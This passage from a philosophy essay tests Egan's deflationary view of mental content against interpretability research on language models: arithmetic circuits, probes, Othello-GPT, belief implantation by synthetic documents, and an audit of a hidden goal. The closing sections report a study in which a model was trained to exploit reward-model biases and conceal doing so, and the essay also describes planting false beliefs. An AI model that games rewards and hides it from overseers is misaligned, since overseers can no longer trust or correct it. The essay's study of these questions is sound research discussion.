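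This suits Egan, who classifies the two networks together by their function and lists the algorithm separately. But it is less clear what makes two algorithms the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply, and the output is the candidate that the groups have in common. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain at a finer level of description, so whether the two algorithms count as the same depends on which level a theorist chooses, and the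 weights don't determine that choice.

Researchers can know a network's weights and the function it computes, yet not find its algorithm until they use the right mathematics. Networks learn to multiply on a dial too, but researchers had concluded that they use a less interpretable method than for addition, because their weights mixed all the frequencies together. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this appearance to an analysis suited to addition. On a dial with 7 positions, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their places in this list, 2 + 4 = 6, and read off the sixth entry, 1, which is where 8 falls on the dial. Putting the numbers in an order of this kind made the weights simple and revealed that the network multiplies by adding, much as a slide rule does.

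### How language models add

A language model learns to add from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three older models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models place each number on a kind of helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 17 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees. Adding these angles gives 72 degrees past a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2, including 52.

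To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums such as 40 + 35 and replaced its vector for 40 with the helix's vector for 17. If the model uses the helix, its score for 52 should rise. On average the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own complete vector for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve instead of the helix. They also found that attention moves the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, that layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and that later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, so by Egan's standards the algorithm still has a gap at its most important point. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities for this step.

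Other studies describe the process differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence of separate circuits for each digit position. Researchers at Anthropic found two parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds 36 and 59, one route gives a sum near 92 and the other a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Results also vary between models. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues changed only the directions that best fit such circles. This had 84 percent of the full effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B but 23 percent in Gemma4-12B. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

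Errors can be as informative as correct answers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. Many of its wrong digits were off by one. The researchers explain this with a "carry potential", the amount that the columns to the right contribute to a column:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\cdots,$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the one after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51, and the whole-number part, 1, is the carry. On their account, the model estimates the potential with some noise, so a true value of 0.98 can easily come out above 1 and produce a carry that shouldn't be there. Errors did cluster near whole numbers, as this predicts.

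Yet the function the weights define has no such noise. Running the same sum again produces the same activations, apart from rounding. The "noise" measures how far the function the model computes departs from addition, which is the function researchers understand and users want. Wen and colleagues call the right digit the "ground truth" and some of the errors "hallucination", and both terms presuppose that the model ought to be adding.

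### Whether "the sum" is a mathematical label

These explanations describe a vector as carrying "the sum", a label that is hard to classify as mathematical or cognitive content in Egan's scheme. In a theory of reaching, the cup is clearly distinct from the vector that represents it. When the ability is adding, however, the cognitive contents are also numbers, so 52 can be both the value of the function and the number the user asked about.

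Cases where the same calculation is applied to different subjects can help separate mathematical content from cognitive content. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 are also active in tables of astronomical observations, where the next entry is a time, and in lists of academic references. After "Polymer, 36, 837," the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's volumes are numbered yearly from 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A theorist could say that the features represent the end of a year in one text and the end of a time in another, but the addition is the same in both, as Egan would expect. The fact that volumes appear yearly belongs in the ecological component.

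Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide broader evidence from three Llama-3 models. They posed the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity may already have contained the answer, so the result shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any format without explaining why they had failed to do so.

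Juan and colleagues asked whether such vectors carry the number itself or only the digit that the model is about to print. They tested Gemma4-12B, which prints numbers one digit at a time, on sums and differences that were typed or drawn as pictures. They found 22 directions of activity that largely control its answer. Nine of them affect the choice of the next digit and 13 do not. When two answers shared their first digit, as 52 and 57 do, swapping the activity along the 13 directions left that digit in place. The following digit changed to match the other number in 77.6 percent of cases, so the model had worked out more than the digit it was printing.

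The directions differed between text and pictures. Directions learned from one format recovered only 53.2 percent of the effect in the other, but a single rotation and change of scale raised this to 91.4 percent. The formats share a structure, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Egan's comparison with measurement would lead one to expect this, and the result can be stated as a pattern of causal relations among inputs, vectors and printed digits.

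The task still influences these studies. Researchers choose prompts that people would read as sums, and they often keep only the ones the model answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a circle of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. Egan can treat all of this as help in finding the function. The stories are harder for her to account for, because nothing about addition explains why a story about buying apples should activate the neurons for adding. To explain that, a theorist has to say what such stories have in common, and the obvious answer is that they describe quantities being combined.

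### Predicting the next word

Most of what a language model does is more like reading the story than adding the numbers. Training defines a target function, which gives the probability of each possible next token in human-written text. But nobody has a compact formula for this function that they could reason from, as they can with addition. The weights give a known function that approximates the target, and neither function is in Egan's toolbox.

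Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used the word "preeclampsia", but it activated features that are also active in texts about the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the model had also linked to the case.

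The researchers had grouped several features because they all respond to texts about preeclampsia, some to its name and others to its symptoms. They were sorting vehicles by apparent content, as Mace and Roskies say neuroscientists do. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn that a correlation between activity and a topic does not establish what the activity represents. They cite a proof that larger models have more accidental correlations. They would also want to know which structures are the vehicles, what those vehicles cause inside the model, and how they contribute to its success or failure. The suppression experiment addresses the second question. Egan could accept its result and say that "preeclampsia" is a placeholder for causes and effects that nobody has yet described mathematically.

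After that reply, she still has to describe the inputs. Texts about preeclampsia may share few words, and in practice people identify them by their meaning. Somebody might one day replace the phrase "texts about preeclampsia" with a list of word patterns, but nobody has a short one. For now, explaining these predictions requires saying what the text is about.

The meaning of a medical note comes from the people who write and read such notes. A theorist can refer to that meaning while describing the model's features only by their causes and effects, so referring to it doesn't imply that the model's states are about the same thing. Human writing is the model's normal environment, so facts about what the writing means would go into the ecological component. Egan's rule against presupposing meaning was for theories of the mind. A theory of a language model can presuppose that human writers and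 readers mean something without circularity, but it then can't serve as a model of how a brain comes to mean anything.

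## Beliefs, goals and user intent attributed to AI systems

A doctor who consulted a language model about the pregnant patient would probably say that it thinks the patient has preeclampsia, or that it wants to rule out something serious, rather than mention its features. Philosophers call states like these *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that the patient has preeclampsia. Whether the doctor is right to talk this way depends partly on what people mean when they attribute beliefs to one another.

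### What "believes that" picks out

On Egan's account, saying that Ana believes it is raining means that something in her causes her to act in certain ways. Egan calls this a "causal complex" in a passage that Orlandi quotes, and the words "that it is raining" are used to specify it. They work like the number in "20°C", which locates the temperature of water on a scale although the water contains no number. Ana's belief need not resemble a sentence, and she need not stand in "some substantive relation to something that means it is raining".

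In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) argued that everyday psychology puts no substantive constraints on how the mind is built. In her book, she adds that people enforce everyday psychology as well as use it. If Ana says the shop is shut and then sets off for it, her friends will ask her to explain herself. This kind of pressure makes people more rational and easier to predict.

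Orlandi doubts that the comparison with temperature is good enough. We can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what choosing a scale for beliefs would mean. The clause "that it is raining" also fits both a belief and a hope. Orlandi's realist will ask why that clause picks out the complex that makes Ana take an umbrella rather than one that makes her laugh uncontrollably, and answers that Ana is related to a representation of the fact that it is raining.

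Egan can account for hope by using the verb, as well as the content, to specify the mental state. A gardener who hopes for rain keeps checking the sky, while one who believes it is raining puts away the watering can. Egan also considers cases like that of Oscar, who has thoughts about water, and his physical duplicate on another planet, who has thoughts about "twater", a different chemical that fills the rivers there. She compares the two contents to 212°F and 100°C because she holds that both pick out the same internal complex. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that 212 and 100 name a single property, whereas water and twater are different substances. But Egan is comparing what the words pick out inside the two men, not the liquids. The objection is stronger if it means that the men are in different mental states, as the philosopher Tyler Burge argued, because Egan's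 comparison assumes that they are in the same one.

Egan thinks that logical relations among sentences model the causes of behavior, but logic alone doesn't determine that a belief is about rain. "If it is raining, the street is wet" has the same form as "if it is snowing, the street is white". To explain why the first sentence suits Ana's state, Egan has to add that rain normally causes that state and that the state normally leads Ana to take an umbrella. Egan can add this because she holds that contents characterize beliefs by their publicly available causes and effects. A realist will reply that these causes and effects are most of what people have meant by a representation relation.

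Egan makes these claims about people, so applying them to language models is an extension. On the most direct extension, "the model believes that the patient has preeclampsia" means that the model contains a causal complex which the clause "that the patient has preeclampsia" usefully picks out. This could be true even if the weights contain no sentence about preeclampsia and the transformer is built differently from a brain. The extension explains what the doctor would mean, but it does not establish whether the model has a mind or whether it contains a suitable complex, which is a question for experiments.

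### Deflating content and deflating AI minds

In the debate about AI, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationism" differently, for the view that every attribution of mental states to language models is misplaced, and "inflationism" for the view that at least some are warranted. Egan's deflationism is about content and applies equally to people and machines, so it doesn't decide between these views. Someone could agree with her about content and think that attributing beliefs to a model is as warranted as attributing them to Ana, or follow Fodor about people and deny that any model has states with content.

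One argument against attributing minds to models is that their successes are fragile. An old riddle asks how a surgeon can say "that boy is my son" when the boy's father has just died, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died, which suggests that they had memorized the answer rather than worked it out. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. This reply shows that a few failures prove little, but not how many would prove something. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors would count against a model.

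A skeptic may also appeal to how a model works or how developers trained it, and say that it has no beliefs because it is only multiplying matrices or only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the skeptic's explanation competes with the one in terms of beliefs and is better. It isn't obvious that the two compete, since explaining a person's behavior in terms of neurons doesn't normally rule out explaining it in terms of beliefs. Nor is the skeptic's explanation clearly better, because "it is multiplying matrices" is consistent with any output and so doesn't predict a particular one.

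This answers the slogan well, but it doesn't apply to a worked-out mechanism like the one for adding on a dial, which predicts outputs and errors in detail. The skeptic's argument is also stronger for some mental states than others. If a model says that it is in pain, its training on many human descriptions of pain may fully explain why, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that this explanation plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is in pain.

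Their own position, *modest inflationism*, allows cautious attributions of mental states that require little of the system that has them. They count belief and desire as undemanding and consciousness as demanding. Their example of an undemanding account of belief is Fodor's, on which a belief is an inner state that has a content and plays the causal role everyday psychology gives to beliefs. A model that met these conditions would have beliefs in a minimal sense, even if human belief involves more. Egan could accept the conclusion but not this argument for it, because Fodor's account requires the inner state to have its content in the strong sense.

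### Representations inside a model

Realists need evidence that models have inner states with content. According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behavior. A street map of Toronto meets these conditions when a driver navigates by it, but not when she uses it to soak up spilled milk.

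The first condition has an exact form. The information that a state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ is

$$I(R,z) = H(z) - H(z\mid R),$$

where $H(z)$ measures how uncertain $z$ is and $H(z\mid R)$ measures how uncertain it remains once $R$ is known. If a text is equally likely to be English or French, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a state in the model indicates the right language 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the state carries about 0.53.

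Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on millions of move lists from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. At its best it proposed legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. When they retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games, it still reached 99.98 percent on games that included the missing ones, so it wasn't looking up games it had memorized. The researchers could also read the board position from the network's activity with a *probe*, a small separate network trained to predict a feature from that activity. When they changed the activity for a black disc on a square to that for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the changed board.

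According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a probe gives very different results when its designers label the discs by black and white than when they label them by whose turn it is. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then $m = ct$ is 1 for discs that belong to the player about to move. If the network stores $m$ and $t$, the color is $c = mt$. A simple probe only adds weighted activities, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product, which is exclusive-or in another notation. The probe would therefore easily distinguish "mine" from "yours" but fail to distinguish black from white.

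So causal facts can favor one candidate content over another, as realists say. But they favor "mine" as a description of how the network stores the position, which Egan would include in her theory as part of the algorithm. It remains open whether the state is about discs on a board at all or only about patterns in lists of moves. Yetman is deliberately neutral on whether models represent the world or only text.

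### Warsaw and Kraków

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to suggest that large language models represent only text. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It can eventually reply to messages about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether such correspondences could give models the connection to the world that the octopus lacks.

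In several language models, the states that color words produce have similarities and differences that partly match those of the colors. But the way the words are used might also match the colors, and the model might be relying only on those patterns of use. Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to the structure of its states, and whether its success depends on that structure matching the world.

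On the first question, he describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that a model added to its internal state when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other prompts, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu", although the intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases. At least some relations between a model's states therefore influence its output.

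For the second question, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, as Shea uses selection and learning for animals. The first stage of training rewards only likely continuations. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers. A network called a *reward model* is trained to predict their preferences and then scores further answers. Because people judge the answers by what they mean, this stage could give the model the task of being right about the world.

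The second stage adds a third candidate, approved answers. If the people comparing answers also think that the capital is Warsaw, they will prefer "Warsaw". They reward answers they believe are true, which are mostly but not always true. Choosing between likely, approved and true answers resembles choosing whether the frog represents a small dark moving thing, food or a fly. A follower of Shea would say that approved answers mattered only because they were usually true. This is less plausible for training than for evolution, because approval changes the weights directly even when the answer is false, whereas frogs got no nutrition from pellets.

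### Interpreting the whole system

Even a complete list of what a model's states represent would not tell us what it believes or wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that a certain group of people is often refused loans, it matters greatly whether the model believes this or aims at it. He proposes a program of *thought logging*, which would record a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, an entry might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

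Chalmers starts from a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which is how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. We already have the computational facts about a trained network, so the problem is closer to a practical one. Chalmers thinks the best theories of content consider both what normally causes a state and what effects it has. He uses notions of goal and model broad enough to apply even to a thermostat, to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds.

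He also wouldn't stop at the algorithm, because a purely computational explanation may be too complicated for people to understand, may predict an action without giving the reason for it, and may miss generalizations. He thinks algorithmic explanations will often predict better, but that both kinds are useful. Egan, who keeps the gloss because people need it to understand, could agree with much of this. The missing generalizations are a bigger problem for her view, because a theory that omits real patterns is not sufficient.

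Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs based on patterns of behavior, without requiring any particular inner state. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, and applies it to robots and language models. Chalmers suggests a more cautious version in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is what interpretationists call a belief, but that Chalmers offers this as the definition of a new word rather than as a theory of belief.

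Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some evidence for the patterns in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable. An interpretationist can take this as evidence that the models have beliefs. On the extension of Egan's view, it shows only that some causal complex makes the attribution useful.

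That extension resembles a proposal by Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models*. They hold that people attribute mental states to one another because this lets them predict behavior while ignoring complicated mechanisms, and they ask when it would make sense to treat models the same way. On the gloss view, unlike interpretationism, what is inside a system still matters, as the case of the two chess computers showed.

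### Reading beliefs and implanting them

Researchers have tried to find beliefs inside models by looking for a direction in a model's activity space that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. Yetman describes a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on the activity of a LLaMA model as it processed true and false statements. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance.

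Later work that Friedman and Duede report suggests an explanation. The model appears to have two relevant directions, one for truth in general and one whose sign also depends on whether the statement is negated. Suppose a true statement scores 1 on the first direction and a false one scores −1. Suppose also that a statement's score on the second direction is its first score multiplied by 2 if it is affirmative and by −2 if it is negated. A probe that adds the two scores gives 1 + 2 = 3 for a true affirmative statement and −1 − 2 = −3 for a false one. But it gives 1 − 2 = −1 for a true negated statement, and so classifies it as false. The probe measures a property that correlates with truth in its training data but differs from it.

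Implanting a belief is a more demanding test than reading one. Earlier researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But as Chalmers notes, the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to the absurd idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The researchers either stated the claim in a persuasive prompt, edited particular weights, or trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

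One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and another model judged which temperature its responses fitted. Prompting the model with the claim and training it on documents both produced responses that fitted 450°F. The researchers then told the model to ignore what it had been taught and answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often stopped asserting the claim. The model trained on documents mostly kept asserting it and argued back, and its internal states for the claim resembled those for claims it had learned normally. Editing the model's weights directly worked badly in all the tests.

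These results fit Egan's account, on which a good attribution picks out a complex with many effects. They also show how an attribution can partly fail. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A realist has to decide whether the model believes the law. On the gloss view, one could explain the model's calculations by saying that it believes the law and its criticism by saying that it doesn't, provided that nobody expects either description to predict both.

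Friedman and Duede also point out that a person can *accept* a claim, treating it as a basis for action, without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief depends on the evidence, so telling them apart requires observing behavior in many settings. They think probes are too coarse for this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has adopted it as its own. The arguments and instructions that Slocum and colleagues used are roughly the right kind of test, and they separate the prompted model from the one trained on documents.

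A purely mathematical description of the trained model would give its new weights and predict every line of the oven code, but it would not show that the code and the maintenance budget would both be right if people baked cakes at 450°F. Someone who knows only that the model "believes" the false law of gravity could guess that its estimate of the chances of finding exoplanets would change, as it did. This is the kind of generalization Chalmers has in mind. As with medical notes, a defender of Egan can put the meaning of the documents in the ecological component, but she cannot learn from the arithmetic alone that 450°F is the wrong temperature.

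### Auditing a model for a hidden goal

Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Chalmers observes that researchers can train a probe for beliefs on sentences labeled true or false, but have no comparable labels for goals. They can instead rely on the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, which he thinks is part of what "believe" and "want" mean. Researchers can therefore learn what a system wants by changing what it believes and observing what it does.

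In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of the reward models that developers use in training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for that. Four teams who knew nothing of this training then investigated the model. Three discovered its objective by searching the training data, examining its internal features and provoking revealing behavior. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed to discover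 it.

The five untrained biases are the study's best evidence that the model has a goal. If it had only picked up 47 separate habits, there would be no reason to expect five more. A goal of earning high scores, combined with what the model learned from the documents about how to earn them, would explain all 52 behaviors. Someone who had only a list of the model's weights could predict each recipe and each piece of code, but would not know why chocolate belongs with the other behaviors. They belong together because the documents describe all of them as ways to earn high scores.

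The audit bears mainly on the model's tendency to act, so it doesn't show that the model has a desire in every sense. Friedman and Duede cite a list of characteristics of desire that includes taking pleasure in getting what one wants, believing it to be good, and having one's attention drawn to information about it. Other research concerns intentions, which involve planning and commitment. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument that certain features inside models, such as those that help choose the rhyme at the end of a couplet, have some but not all of the marks of intentions.

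### What a model registers about its user

To help someone, a model needs some representation of what that person wants. Bender and her colleagues denied that a language model's text could be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues think this claim is unproven, because training on human preferences favors models that track what people want.

So far, researchers have found it easier to read what kind of person a model takes its user to be than what it takes the user to want. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of a LLaMA chatbot to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed these traits next to the chat window and let people change them, which altered the chatbot's internal state and its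 answers. The traits therefore affect what the chatbot treats as a helpful answer, even though they don't describe the user's wishes.

Suppose a plumber with no degree writes like a professor, and the chatbot enters the state that normally occurs with graduates. The state is mistaken if it represents that the user is a graduate, but accurate if it represents that the text reads like a graduate's. The probe and intervention results fit both contents, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. The plumber gets an answer he can't use, so he will naturally say that the chatbot misjudged him. The gloss view allows him to say this because he is asking about the help he received. An engineer who wants to know which words triggered the state may prefer to say that it represents how the text reads.

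A model may encode a belief that researchers can read from its internal states but that it does not use. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) tests whether two recommendation models use the degrees of belief they encode about four features. The researchers averaged the internal states of 500 samples in which a belief was especially strong, inserted the result into the model, and checked whether the recommendation changed as the new belief implied. It partly did in BayesLM, but in OracleLM the balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. Even in BayesLM, the upper layers contained beliefs that the researchers could read but could not use to steer the model. Yetman and a defender of Egan would agree that labelling an unused state explains nothing about the recommendation.

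### Being wrong about a model's goal

A deflationist can hold that "goal" belongs to a gloss and still say that a developer has attributed the wrong goal to a model. Suppose the developer of the audited model had seen only its good answers and said that it wanted to help its users. Her description would lead one to expect the model to leave chocolate out of a recipe that is better without it, but the model puts it in. Her mistake is like saying that water at 20°C is at 30°C. She would have been wrong even without an audit, because the causes of the model's behavior were already there.

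On this view, one attribution is better than another if it fits the results when researchers change the model's states or its information, and if it still fits in settings unlike those that suggested it. Friedman and Duede are right to insist on a wide range of settings, since a helpful model and one that produces whatever its reward model scores highly may act alike in most conversations. After these tests, the developer's interests affect how detailed the description should be and which of the remaining attributions is easiest to reason with.

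A realist will reply that this makes the developer wrong about the model's behavior and its causes, but not about its goal. If "it wants to help" is a convenient description for some purpose, perhaps for a product that never touches on any of the 52 biases, the deflationist seems to have no grounds for objecting. The deflationist can answer that a purpose selects among descriptions that fit the causes, and that this one fits only while the model is used only in that product. But she has to admit that if two goals fitted all the causes equally well, there would be no fact about which one the model had.

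Following Williams, the realist can offer what the training reinforced as such a fact. In this case, though, the training history fits both "it wants to do these 47 things" and "it wants high scores", because every rewarded response displayed one of the 47 biases and was also of a kind that, according to the documents, reward models rate highly. The behavior on the other five biases distinguishes the two, and the deflationist can use that evidence as readily as the realist can.

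It remains possible that the model wants high scores, or that it wants to do whatever the documents describe. An experimenter could try to separate these by showing the model real scores that contradict the documents and seeing which it follows. If it followed the scores, both sides would agree that a developer who had chosen the other description was wrong. They would disagree only about goals that no such experiment could tell apart. For a developer who wants to correct the model, ordinary mistakes are a greater risk. If she thinks it has 47 bad habits when it has 52, it may still have the other five after she trains out those 47.
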